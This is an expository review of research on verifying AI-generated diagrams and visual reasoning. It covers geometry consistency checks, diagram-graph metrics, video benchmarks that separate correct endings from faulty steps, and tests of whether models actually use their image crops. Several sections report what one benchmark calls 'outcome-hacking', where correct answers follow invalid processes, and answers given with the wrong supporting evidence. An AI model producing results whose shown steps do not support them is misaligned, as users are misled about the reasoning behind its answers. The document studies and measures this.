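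(−1 × 11 + 5 × 0) / (√26 × 11) ≈ −0.196,

which makes the angle about 101.3°. The base is 11 and the height is 5, so the area is 27.5. With a tolerance of 1%, the program would report:

| Claim in the text | Value in the diagram | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Angle at C is 90° | 101.3° | Fails |
| CA is 5 | √26 ≈ 5.10 | Fails |
| CB is 12 | 11 | Fails |
| Area is 30 | 27.5 | Fails |
| C has a right-angle mark | Mark at C | Passes |

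The answer is right, but the diagram contradicts it. All four failures come from one wrong coordinate, and moving C to (0, 0) would fix them. The number of failed tests therefore doesn't show how many mistakes the model made.

The result also depends on which tests the program runs. A and B are exactly 13 units apart, the correct length for the hypotenuse, so a program that tested only the hypotenuse and the right-angle mark would pass this diagram. With a tolerance of 5%, the leg CA would pass as well.

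A model may also draw a correct triangle at half size, so it is usually better to compare ratios or angles, which don't depend on scale, than lengths. The ratio of the legs should be 5/12, or about 0.42, but in this diagram it is 0.46.

### How often generated problems fail

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) used tests like these to filter training data in *Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch*. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote each geometry problem with its reasoning and answer. In a separate step, the model wrote the drawing code from the problem statement alone, so the answer couldn't leak into the diagram.

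A language model read the text of 35,297 candidate problems and rejected 10,510 for inconsistencies. The text of the remaining 24,787 seemed sound, but coordinate tests rejected 4,171 of them (17%) because the coordinates broke a stated condition or gave a different answer. A failed test doesn't show whether the text or the code is wrong. The code may have misplaced a point, or the text may describe a figure that can't exist.

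After two further filters, 18,176 problems remained. Lin and colleagues inspected about 1% by hand and found no mistakes, but that sample is too small to rule out a 1% error rate.

Tolerances can also make a numerical test accept an impossible figure. If a text describes a right triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13.01, the last length is wrong by less than a tenth of a percent, and the test may pass it. *VeriGeo* (Duan, Liu and Xia, 2026) therefore adds an algebraic check, which turns every stated relation into an equation and tries to solve them all together. A language model then looks for contradictions among the problem, the diagram and the solution.

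They asked five models to invent 450 problems each, with diagrams and solutions. If a check failed, the model saw the error and had one chance to repair its work at that stage. The results, in percent:

| Model | Passed at once | Passed after repair | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 20.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.2 | 30.7 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.6 | 32.4 | 58.0 |
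| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.4 | 9.6 | 88.0 |

The models had to express their diagrams in a special set of drawing commands, and some may have failed because they used the commands badly, so the failure rate does not measure how often text and diagrams disagree. GPT-5.4's score rose from 9.6% to 42% when given its errors, so many of its failures were easy to repair.

### Rules against judge models

A program can also test whether a diagram's labels match its shapes. *DiagramIR* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) did this for 386 geometric diagrams that an AI assistant had drawn for maths teachers in TikZ, a drawing language for typeset documents. TikZ code is awkward to test directly because it can contain loops, shortcuts and relative positions. A language model therefore first translates the code into a structured record of shapes, lines, arcs and labels, and a program then checks the record against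 fixed rules.

To test lengths, the rules attach each number to the nearest line. For two lines with drawn lengths *m*₁ and *m*₂ and labels *v*₁ and *v*₂, they report a mismatch if

|*m*₁*v*₂ − *m*₂*v*₁| > ε × max(*m*₁*v*₂, *m*₂*v*₁),

where ε is the tolerance. For the legs of the misdrawn triangle, the two products are 5.10 × 12 = 61.2 and 11 × 5 = 55. They differ by 10%, so any smaller tolerance would expose the error.

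People rated the same diagrams on six criteria. The table shows the agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, between their ratings and the verdicts from two methods that used GPT-5. In the first, GPT-5 only translated the code, and the verdict came from the rules. In the second, GPT-5 judged the diagram from the code and the image.

| Criterion | Rules | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled angles match the drawing | 0.64 | 0.80 |
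| Labelled lengths and areas match the proportions | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Labels belong to the right elements | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Nothing is cut off | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Elements are large enough to read | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Nothing overlaps badly | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Overall | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The rules score higher overall because they are much better at layout, but the judge agrees with people more often on the three criteria about the diagram's content. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write a rule for where an angle label should go, but easy to see from an image whether the label is in the right place. With the small model GPT-4.1 mini as translator, the rules came close to GPT-5's overall score as a judge at a tenth of the cost.

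The kappas for content are also inflated. Only 46 of the 386 diagrams had a labelled angle, and the calculation gives credit for agreeing that the angle criterion doesn't apply to the other 340. Among the 46, people found 10 wrong angles. The rules caught 4 of them and raised 8 false alarms, for a kappa of only 0.17. The judge's scores are probably inflated in the same way.

### Boxes, arrows and automata

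Many diagrams have no meaningful lengths or angles. The content of a flow chart, for example, is its boxes and how the arrows connect them. *DiagramEval* (Liang and You, 2025) treats such a diagram as a graph, with each text box as a node and each arrow as a directed edge, and compares the graph of a generated diagram with that of a reference diagram.

The first score, node alignment, concerns the boxes. If *M* boxes in the generated diagram match boxes in the reference closely enough in wording, then

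precision = *M* / boxes generated, recall = *M* / boxes in the reference,

and the F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The second score, path alignment, applies the same formulas to ordered pairs of matched boxes. A pair counts if the arrows lead from the first box to the second, directly or through other boxes. Suppose the reference runs Input → Encoder → Decoder → Output, and the generated diagram has the same boxes but reverses the last arrow. Node F1 is 1. The reference has six connected pairs and the generated diagram has four, of which three are correct. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6 and path F1 is 0.6.

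Liang and You count paths so that a diagram can skip an unimportant box without penalty. As written, though, their definition removes unmatched boxes before checking for paths. If the reference shows Input → Encoder → Decoder and the generated diagram shows Input → Decoder, removing Encoder breaks the reference's path from Input to Decoder, so the sensible shortcut counts as an error.

They had three models draw the main diagrams of 361 computer-vision papers as SVG, a text format for graphics:

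| Model | Node F1 | Path F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Claude and Llama have the same node score for different reasons. Claude drew an average of 32 boxes per diagram and recovered half of the boxes in the reference, but most of the boxes it drew had no match. Llama drew an average of 11, with fewer unmatched boxes, but missed more of the reference boxes.

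Across 50 of Gemini's diagrams, human ratings of whether the two diagrams expressed the same logic had a correlation of 0.43 with node F1, 0.41 with path F1 and about 0.1 with CLIPScore, a common measure of overall similarity. One diagram with all the right words but no clear flow received a perfect CLIPScore and a path F1 of 0.

Even with SVG code, a vision model had to find the arrows. People checked one arrow that the model reported per diagram, and found that 86% were real in the reference diagrams and 90% in the generated ones. If 88% of reported arrows are real and the errors are independent, all three arrows in a three-step path are real only 68% of the time. The check also didn't count arrows the model missed.

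A program can check diagrams of finite automata more exactly. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between states. Its diagram shows the states as circles and the moves as labelled arrows. A program can reduce the diagram to a list of entries such as "from state 1, on reading 0, go to state 2", together with the start state and the accepting states. It can then compare this list with the one in the text, without needing a tolerance or scale. A program can also determine whether two deterministic automata accept exactly the same strings, even if they use different states.

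Young, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text to Automata Diagrams*, compared two ways of drawing such diagrams, though people did the scoring. GPT-4o described students' exam sketches, and a person corrected the descriptions. GPT-4o then redrew the sketches from each version, once by writing TikZ code and once by generating an image. Two people scored 20 diagrams of each kind from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the sketch:

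| Description | TikZ code | Generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by a person | 4.65 | 3.60 |
| Uncorrected | 2.95 | 2.85 |

Code was a full point better when the description was right but hardly better when it was wrong, because software reproduces the description's errors, such as a missing transition. The comparison makes code look somewhat better than it is, since only 129 of the roughly 190 programs written from corrected descriptions compiled, and the rest produced no diagram to score.

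### Extra lines in geometry problems

Many geometry problems become easier with an auxiliary line, such as a perpendicular from a corner to the opposite side. A model that draws one and then reasons from the new diagram must place the line correctly.

*Thinking with Constructions* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MathCanvas-7B, a unified model, drew figures with curved lines and missed intersections, then reasoned from properties that the real figure didn't have. Zhao and colleagues call this a "Visual-Logic Mismatch". On their set of 1,679 problems, MathCanvas scored 24.6% and two versions of BAGEL scored 12% to 13%. InternVL3.5-8B, which replies only in text, scored 36.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.2%.

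These models differ in much more than whether they draw, so the scores don't show how many errors came from bad figures. The published examples show that a distorted figure can make a solution go wrong, but not how often this happens.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues supplied the auxiliary line themselves, as a written instruction, a correct picture (an oracle image) or both. Accuracy barely moved:

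| Help given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 23.7% |
| Written instruction | 24.2% |
| Correct picture | 23.3% |
| Both | 24.9% |

They then picked 200 problems that the model had solved with the instruction but not with the picture, and redrew the auxiliary lines in bold red. The picture-only score rose to 24.4%, but it had started at zero, so a new attempt could only raise it. If correct pictures help this little, fixing distorted ones wouldn't by itself make such a model good at geometry.

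*MetaReason* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to draw diagrams instead of having a model draw them freehand. One model converts the original figure into a record of named points, lines and circles. A second model compares a picture made from this record with the original. If they don't match, the system solves the problem in words alone. If they do, a third model reasons about the problem and can call three tools, which draw a segment, mark an intersection or drop a perpendicular. The software calculates the new coordinates, updates the record and redraws the figure. When the model calls the tool to drop a perpendicular from P to AC, for example, the new line is perpendicular to AC to within rounding error.

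Yin and colleagues tested the system on ExamGeo, their own set of 1,000 exam problems, and on two existing sets. Accuracy, in percent:

| System | How it draws | ExamGeo | GeoLaux-mini | GeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaReason | Edits a record | 56.1 | 80.1 | 87.5 |
| MetaReason's model, words only | – | 48.1 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 48.7 | 76.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 48.0 | 56.1 | 94.7 |
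| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 36.0 | 67.9 | 97.1 |
| BAGEL-Canvas | Generates pixels | 19.8 | 37.1 | 82.4 |
| CodePlot-CoT | Writes code for each figure | 10.7 | 14.5 | 16.4 |

CodePlot-CoT draws with code but came last on every set. Even with exact rendering, a figure is wrong if the model writes the wrong coordinates. CodePlot-CoT has to write a complete program for every figure, whereas MetaReason only adds a line to an existing record.

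The first two rows give the best estimate of how much drawing helps, which is 4.5 to 10.4 points. This may be too high, because the last stage of training used only examples with drawings, and the words-only version then had to answer without them. Yin and colleagues also report a gain of 43 points over the untrained model on ExamGeo. The untrained model scored 12% to 14% at every level of difficulty, including on problems that 80% of people solve, so its low scores probably had a cause other than hard geometry, perhaps unfinished answers.

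### Wrong verdicts and missed errors

Textbook figures are often "not to scale", and in those figures a drawn length that doesn't match its label is not a contradiction. With GPT-5 as translator, Kumar and colleagues' length rule flagged 71 diagrams, but people had accepted the proportions in 38 of them. It also missed 17 of the 50 diagrams that people had marked as wrong. Some of the false alarms may come from numbers attached to the wrong line, but a strict rule will also reject rough proportions that a teacher would accept.

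If the caption of the misdrawn triangle said "not to scale", the program would have to ignore the measured lengths, angle and area. It could check only the labels and the right-angle mark, and the diagram would pass. So whoever builds the check has to decide which properties a diagram is supposed to show accurately.

A diagram can also have correct coordinates and still be unreadable. If a line runs through the label "12", the diagram can pass every test of length and angle even though the student can't read the number. People found serious overlaps in 89 of the 386 TikZ diagrams (23%) and parts cut off in 41. Rules for detecting overlap help, but Kumar and colleagues' rule missed 28 of the 89 cases.

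When only pixels are available, the result depends on how well a model reads the image. MetaReason's reader produced a fully consistent record for 82.0% of a sample of GeoQA figures, but only 52.5% of the more complex ones in ExamGeo, so the system probably had to solve nearly half the ExamGeo problems without drawing. Diagrams drawn with code can be checked without reading an image. Bi and colleagues had models draw school diagrams this way, so they could have used a program to compare sides AB and AC in the triangle where the two should have been equal.

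Bansal (2026), in *Sketch2Feedback*, tested a rule-based checker on images made to look like students' sketches. Older image-processing methods find the arrows, wires and components, and rules compare them with what the exercise requires. A small language model then explains the errors, but only those the rules have reported. Bansal compared this checker with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older vision-language model that looked for errors directly, on 40 force diagrams and 40 circuits. The table shows F1 scores for finding errors, overall and by type:

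| Error | Rules | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| All force diagrams | 0.263 | 0.471 |
| Force in the wrong direction | 0.500 | 0 |
| Missing force | 0 | 0.745 |
| Extra force | 0 | 0.154 |
| All circuits | 0.329 | 0.038 |
| Missing ground connection | 0.558 | 0.091 |
| Missing component | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong polarity | 0 | 0 |

The rules never found a missing force, because the checker couldn't tell an absent arrow from one that the image processing had overlooked. On circuits, Bansal reports a false-error rate of 0.925 for the checker and attributes it to parts that the image processing detected but that weren't there. This rate can't be the share of false errors among those counted in the F1 score, because about half of those were real. It equals 37 out of 40, so it may be the share of circuits with at least one false error. The language model added none of these false errors, so the obvious fix would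 be to improve the image processing.

Even a program that read diagrams perfectly would miss an error that no rule describes. Bansal's language model can't mention such an error, because it is allowed to explain only what the rules detect. Duan and colleagues' final check, in which a language model reads everything together, gives an idea of how much geometric rules can miss. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 170 failures occurred at that check, compared with 406 problems that the system eventually accepted. These failures include unsupported steps and overlooked cases as well as conflicts with the diagram, and finding them still depends on a judge model.

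## Inspecting the steps behind correct answers

Researchers measure how often a right answer follows a wrong picture by examining the pictures that precede correct final answers. Most of this work uses generated video, because a video shows the steps in order.

Suppose a model makes 100 videos in which a line travels through a maze. In 60 of them the line reaches the exit, but in 24 of those 60 it crosses a wall on the way. The rate of bad steps among correct answers is 24/60, or 40%. If the line also crosses a wall in 36 of the 40 videos that miss the exit, the rate among all videos is 60%. The 40% rate is useful to someone who has a right answer and wants to know whether to trust the steps behind it. It is a poor measure of how well the model draws in general, because it excludes the failures, where bad steps are probably most common.

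The share of correct answers with bad steps can also mislead readers who compare models. Say an older model solves 40 easy problems, with bad steps in 10 of them (25%). A newer model does equally well on those. It also solves 20 hard problems that the older model fails, but 12 of those solutions have bad steps. Its share is 22/60, or 37%, although it is at least as good on every problem.

### An audit of Sora-2's written working

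Tong and colleagues applied this design to Sora-2, whose spoken answers were usually more accurate than the ones it wrote on screen. They took 115 solutions in which both answers were right and sorted the written working by hand:

| Category | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completely correct | Clear working with no errors | 13.91% |
| Unreadable or incorrect logic | Writing too garbled to follow, clear logical mistakes or major omissions | 43.48% |
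| Correct logic with writing errors | Mistakes of expression, but recognisably sound logic | 42.61% for these three together |
| Missing process | Nothing but the answer, or meaningless scribbles | |
| Process unnecessary | The problem needs no written working | |

Only 16 of the 115 solutions had fully correct working, and 50 were unreadable or illogical. Even if the other 49 contained only writing errors, no more than 65 (57%) had recognisably sound logic.

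The category behind the 43.48% figure includes both illegible writing and false logic, so the figure is not a rate of bad reasoning. If a language model inside Sora-2 solves the problem and the video generator copies out the solution, as happened with Wan 2.5, much of the garbling could come from copying errors.

Sora-2 may also have left out some of the working because the prompt told it to. For four of the test sets, which supply 541 of the 1,453 text-based problems, the prompt asked for the answer with no explanation. The overall result would still be poor even if none of the other 49 solutions needed any working, because only 16 of the remaining 66 (24%) were fully correct. Tong and colleagues also required the answer on screen to be right, which removed many of the videos with the worst writing, so the working behind all of Sora-2's correct spoken answers is probably worse.

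### Requiring every frame to be valid

Li, Gu and colleagues (December 2025) automated this kind of inspection in *VIPER*. Their benchmark has 309 items in 16 tasks, including mazes, one-move checkmates, maths on a whiteboard, rolling dice and physics experiments. Each item's prompt states a target, such as reaching the end of the maze, but usually leaves the constraints unstated, such as not crossing walls.

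Their measure is process-outcome consistency, or POC@*r*, where *r* is the number of frames sampled per second. GPT-5 receives the sampled frames, the constraints and, where available, a reference solution, and makes two decisions:

- Outcome consistency, OC@*r*, is 1 if at least one sampled frame meets the target, and 0 otherwise.
- Process consistency, PC@*r*, is 1 if every sampled frame obeys the constraints, and 0 otherwise.

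POC@*r* is the product of OC and PC, so a video scores 1 only if it passes both tests. A video whose line cuts through a wall and then reaches the exit has an OC of 1 and a PC of 0, so its POC is 0.

The next table gives the averages at one frame per second, in percent. The last column is (OC − POC) / OC, the share of correct-outcome videos that broke a constraint somewhere.

| Model | Correct outcome (OC) | Correct outcome and process (POC) | Bad process among correct outcomes |
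|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 47.0 | 23.3 | 50 |
| Veo 3.1 | 56.1 | 20.3 | 64 |
| Wan 2.6 | 42.6 | 18.6 | 56 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 41.1 | 9.5 | 77 |
| Hunyuan 1.5 | 27.5 | 8.1 | 71 |
| Wan 2.2 | 26.6 | 7.7 | 71 |

Li and colleagues instead report OC − POC, which they call the rate of "outcome-hacking". For Veo 3.1, this is 35.8% of all videos, or 64% of those with correct outcomes. Their published figure for Wan 2.2, 27.9%, must be a mistake, because it is higher than the model's share of correct outcomes. The subtraction gives 18.9%.

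Whether Veo 3.1 or Sora 2 looks worse depends on the tasks. In a pilot study, Li and colleagues picked 50 tasks in which the process was crucial, and graded the last frame and then the whole video. Veo 3.1 had 33 correct last frames but only 15 correct videos, so 55% of its correct endings followed a bad process. Sora 2 had 35 correct last frames and 12 correct videos, which puts its rate at 66%. On the full benchmark, Veo 3.1 has the higher rate of correct endings that follow a bad process.

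Sampling more frames makes the test stricter:

| Frames per second | Veo 3.1: OC | PC | POC | Sora 2: OC | PC | POC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 28.2 | 47.1 | 35.4 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 59.7 | 21.8 | 20.3 | 51.8 | 31.0 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 32.0 | 21.9 |

Sampling more frames from a video gives more chances to find the target and to catch a broken rule. If the denser sample includes the sparser one, OC should never fall and PC should never rise. Yet Veo's OC falls at each step, and Sora's PC rises slightly between one and two frames per second. Noise in the judge's verdicts probably explains these small reversals. The OC values at one frame per second also differ from the main results by 4 to 5 points. Noise can't easily explain why Veo's PC halves. Two frames per second may still miss a wall crossing that lasts a quarter of a second, so the true share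 of flawless videos could be even lower.

However, PC also penalises errors that had no part in reaching the answer. A checkmate in one move takes a second or two, but the generator has to fill the rest of the clip. Li and colleagues found that models often keep changing the scene after completing the task. Models also alter backgrounds or add unrelated objects. If a bishop delivers mate correctly and a pawn then drifts across the board, the video counts as a correct outcome with a bad process. A measure that stopped at the first frame meeting the target would better assess how the model reached the answer.

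Errors by the judge are a smaller worry. With a detailed rubric, GPT-5's verdicts generally matched those of human experts more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% without one. Even if GPT-5 had misjudged a tenth of Veo's videos, and all of its mistakes were rejections of sound videos, Veo would still have broken a constraint in 46% of its correct outcomes.

Few of the failures come from not knowing the rules. When Li and colleagues added the constraints to the prompt, Veo's POC rose only from 20.3% to 22.7%. The score rose 11 points on rule-based puzzles and fell 3 on planning. Generating eight videos per item helped far more. Sora 2 then made at least one fully valid video for 58.6% of the items, up from 23.3% with one video per item, but a user would still have to identify the valid one.

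For problems solved in writing, the two studies of Sora-2 are hard to reconcile. In VIPER, 58.3% of all Sora-2's videos in this category had both a right answer and valid working. In Tong and colleagues' audit, only 14% of solutions had fully correct working, although all of them had right answers. The problems and prompts differed, and the human auditors counted writing errors that GPT-5 may not have counted in VIPER. Without those errors, the auditors' figure could have been as high as 57%, so the definition of a bad step can apparently change the result by a factor of four.

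### Scores that don't follow individual videos

Two benchmarks from 2026 also separate endings from steps, but by comparing averages, which answers a different question.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, give a generator a first image and ask what happens next, for instance when someone whips away a tablecloth. Each of the 436 cases comes with five to seven questions about the video. Qwen3.5-27B answers them from the frames, then marks each answer right or wrong in a separate step. The questions are of four types: states (what is there at the start or end), details (such as colours and counts), order (what happened before what) and mechanism (why it happened). The reasoning gap is

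(state score + detail score) / 2 − (order score + mechanism score) / 2.

A large positive gap is meant to expose videos that look right in still frames but go wrong in motion. These are the scores for four of the models at four frames per second, in percent:

| Model | State | Detail | Order | Mechanism | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 56.3 | 39.0 | 31.7 | 36.6 | 13.5 |
| Kling | 46.4 | 36.5 | 25.9 | 32.6 | 12.2 |
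| Veo 3.1 Fast | 41.9 | 40.9 | 30.2 | 30.9 | 10.8 |
| LTX 2.3 | 24.0 | 20.7 | 6.0 | 14.7 | 12.1 |

Kling's average for order and mechanism is 71% of its average for states and details, while LTX 2.3's is only 46%. The gap between the two averages is almost the same for both models because LTX scores poorly on everything. Wu and colleagues also report the order-and-mechanism average divided by overall accuracy. This ratio separates closed models, at 0.71 to 0.91, from open ones, at 0.54 to 0.63.

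Neither figure measures how often correct endings follow bad steps. The gap compares different questions, so it would be positive even for perfect videos if questions about order were harder for Qwen to answer from sampled frames. Across six closed systems, the average gap shrank from 12 points at two frames per second to about 10 at eight, which is some evidence of this effect. Running the same questions on real footage would provide a baseline. The state questions can also be about the start of the video, where the user supplied the picture, so a model can score points for a correct "outcome" by leaving the scene unchanged.

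Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MME-CoF-Pro*, look at steps more directly. For each of 303 tasks, annotators listed the steps that a correct video must contain. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides which of them appear, and the Reasoning Score is the share completed. A separate Consistency Score covers abrupt changes in content from frame to frame. Each model did the tasks with and without a written hint that described the key steps. The results below are for tasks that require close inspection of a detail in an image:

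| Model | Reasoning Score | Change with hint | Consistency Score | Change with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 61.5 | +18.6 | 51.2 | 0.0 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 65.7 | +6.0 | 47.6 | −1.8 |
| Sora 2 | 40.3 | +27.8 | 22.8 | +13.3 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 19.8 | +29.3 | 50.0 | +7.6 |
| Seedance 1.0 Fast | 26.1 | +11.7 | 55.6 | −13.3 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 30.2 | +8.1 | 36.1 | −10.6 |
| Kling 2.1 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 64.7 | −16.6 |

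Six of the seven models completed more steps with the hint. Consistency between frames rose for two of those six, stayed level for one and fell for three. A model can therefore complete more of the required steps without making its frames more consistent.

The higher Reasoning Scores are weak evidence of better reasoning, because the hint describes the same key steps that the score counts. A model can improve its score just by drawing them. High consistency isn't evidence of good steps either. Without a hint, Kling had the highest Consistency Score but completed almost none of the steps, which is the result a nearly motionless video would get.

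Qi and colleagues compared the Reasoning Score with ten people's marks for ten videos and found a rank correlation of 0.61. With so few videos, that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Can the last frame stand in for the steps?

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *V-ReasonBench*, argue against having models judge the middle of a video. Model judges misread small grid cells and thin lines, and they can get events in the wrong order or report steps that never happened. Annotating every step by hand is expensive. Luo and colleagues therefore score only the last frame, which would be enough for the tasks they favour, where "any process error necessarily yields an incorrect terminal state".

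The worry about using models to judge middle frames is reasonable, but the failures given as examples come from models comparing a final image with the correct final image. The evidence for middle frames comes from other studies of how models misread video. VIPER's results suggest that a detailed rubric removes much of the problem, at least on its tasks.

Luo and colleagues also publish examples that show why the choice of task matters. While designing the benchmark, they saw two videos in which only the last frame was correct. In one, a mouse passed through solid walls to reach the cheese at the end of a maze. In the other, a Newton's cradle (a row of hanging steel balls) stayed still when the first ball was released, instead of passing on the motion.

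Neither task is among the 13 in the finished benchmark, so these examples don't refute the approach. It still depends on the last frame recording the steps, which happens in some of the remaining tasks. In one, the model draws curves to connect circles of the same colour, and the curves stay on screen, so the last frame shows whether any of them cross. A mouse moving through a maze leaves no record of its route, but Tong and colleagues had Sora-2 draw the route as a red path, which a program then compared with the walls in the original image.

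The principle is sound, but other tasks in V-ReasonBench don't follow it, because they leave no such record. In Block Sliding, the model has to show which objects slide down a slope and is scored on where they end up. An answer could pass even if a block sank through the slope or vanished and reappeared at the bottom. In a comparison that uses this task, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the motion in between may look physically inconsistent. In another task, liquid in two connected tubes has to settle at the same height, and the last frame doesn't show how it got there.

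The automatic scores matched human verdicts 97% of the time, but this doesn't show that the steps were correct, because the people also judged only whether the final frame was correct. The main score also makes it easier to pass by luck, because each model makes five videos per item and passes if any one of them ends correctly.

Tasks in which every process error spoils the final result can't measure how often models reach correct results through faulty steps, because that rate would be zero by design. Such tasks are suited to ranking what models can do. Measuring hidden errors requires tasks in which faulty steps can still lead to a correct result, and a way to check those steps. For many of these tasks, a program could do the checking, for instance by comparing the mouse's position with the walls in every frame, which would avoid the unreliable judge.

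### Do animated explanations expose bad reasoning?

These tests all treat pictures as steps towards an answer. Ku, Chong and colleagues studied pictures that explain an already known result in *TheoremExplainAgent* (February 2025). Their system plans an explanation of a theorem and uses Manim code to animate it in videos that can run for more than five minutes. They tested it on 240 theorems from several scientific fields. The version built on OpenAI's o3-mini completed 93.8% of the videos and scored 0.77 out of 1 overall.

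Ku and colleagues argue that visual explanations reveal deeper flaws in reasoning that written ones hide. This is plausible because an animation of a geometric proof has to show where every piece goes, while a written explanation can leave that out. For example, a model can write "rearrange the pieces to fill the larger square", which is true of many proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, without being able to place the pieces correctly.

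But a piece in the wrong place could also come from a mistake in the code. Ku and colleagues found minor layout problems in most of the videos, so the drawing often didn't match what was planned. If the written plan gives the right position, the error is in the drawing. If the plan is wrong too, a careful reader could have caught the error in the text. Supporting the claim requires cases where the text is too vague to be wrong but the animation shows something false. Even then, the model might have answered correctly if asked in words where the piece goes. Counting such cases and asking that question in each would show how much the animation adds.

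### Right answers with the wrong evidence

A model can also show its evidence by marking the part of an existing diagram that supports its answer. *DRAGON* (2026) tests this and finds that models can answer a question about a diagram correctly while marking the wrong regions.

A model asked for the hypotenuse of the 6-8-10 triangle might answer 10 but draw a box around the side labelled 6. It may have recalled the answer from similar problems without using the diagram, or it may have read the 10 from the correct side and then given poor coordinates for the box, since locating a region is a separate skill from reading it. The marked region alone can't distinguish these explanations, but changing the label on the hypotenuse could, because a model that reads its answer from the label should change its answer too.

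## Changing the picture to see whether the answer moves

A model's answer can agree with a diagram the model didn't use, so researchers change the diagram and check whether the answer changes too. For example, they might change the hypotenuse label from 10 to 11 on a right triangle whose other sides are 6 and 8. If the answer changes to 11, the model was relying on the label. If the answer stays at 10, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the diagram or may have detected that 11 doesn't fit the other two sides.

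### Swapping one crop for another

Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two 2025 models that zoom in on parts of a photograph while they reason. The pictures in this test are crops of the input, not diagrams the model drew. The questions come from the V* and HR-Bench test sets and are about small details in large photographs.

For each question, they kept a record of the model's reasoning and crops, altered one or the other, and had the model answer again. They defined two effects:

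textual effect = accuracy with altered text − accuracy with nothing altered

visual effect = accuracy with altered crops − accuracy with nothing altered

GPT-4o altered the text by inserting a single mistake into the reasoning, such as a wrong colour. A program altered a crop by moving and resizing its rectangle until the area shared by the old and new rectangles was less than a tenth of the total area they covered.

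The table gives accuracy in percent and effects in percentage points. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o judged the original crops relevant and sufficient.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Textual effect | Visual effect | Relevant | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* | 89.0 | −13.09 | −1.05 | 50% | 59% |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | 76.3 | −13.25 | −0.75 | 38% | 44% |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | 70.8 | −9.00 | +0.12 | 24% | 26% |
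| Pixel-Reasoner, V* | 87.4 | −8.20 | −1.64 | 26% | 41% |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | 76.1 | −4.51 | −0.14 | 32% | 42% |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | 73.7 | −3.16 | −0.55 | 22% | 34% |

All six textual effects are statistically significant, and none of the visual effects is. Liu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where the answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the change made no difference, these questions should split about evenly between the two directions.

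The published figures are enough to work out how many of DeepEyes's answers changed in each direction on the 191 questions of V*. Replacing the crops turned 4 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right. Six coin tosses give a split at least that uneven 69% of the time, so this is no evidence of an effect. Planting mistakes in the text turned 33 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, a split that coin tosses would almost never give.

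Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore their crops. But comparing altered crops with altered text exaggerates the difference, because the two changes aren't equivalent. GPT-4o had to choose the mistake it planted in the text from the wrong answer options, so the altered text supported a specific wrong answer. An altered crop only showed another part of the photograph, and the model could still see the whole photograph. A crop showing the object in the wrong colour would have been a closer match to the altered text.

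The last two columns suggest that the visual effects may also be small because the crops are often uninformative. A crop is relevant if it supports the model's answer, and crops are sufficient if GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from them alone. On V*, human annotators agreed with about 90% of GPT-4o's verdicts on each criterion. Half of DeepEyes' crops on V* didn't support its answer, and they covered less than 1% of the photograph on average. Swapping one uninformative crop for another can't change much, even if the model uses every crop it receives. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to choose better crops, the visual effect on V* grew to −3.66 points, which is significant.

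### Corrupting the crops while the model reasons

Keeping the old text also has a flaw. Suppose a model zooms in on a glove and then writes that the glove is rubber. If a researcher later swaps the crop but keeps that sentence, the model can copy its answer from the text.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, rejected replayed reasoning for this reason. Replaying only the positions of the crops would avoid the leak, but the model then couldn't respond to what each crop showed. They therefore corrupted the crops during the run. Each time a model zoomed in, it received a crop of the same shape from a random place in the photograph before writing its next thought.

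They tested six open models on five sets of questions. A model that asked for more than 12 crops without answering was marked wrong. These are the results on V*, in percent:

| Model | No zooming | Real crops | Random crops | Reached the limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
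| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

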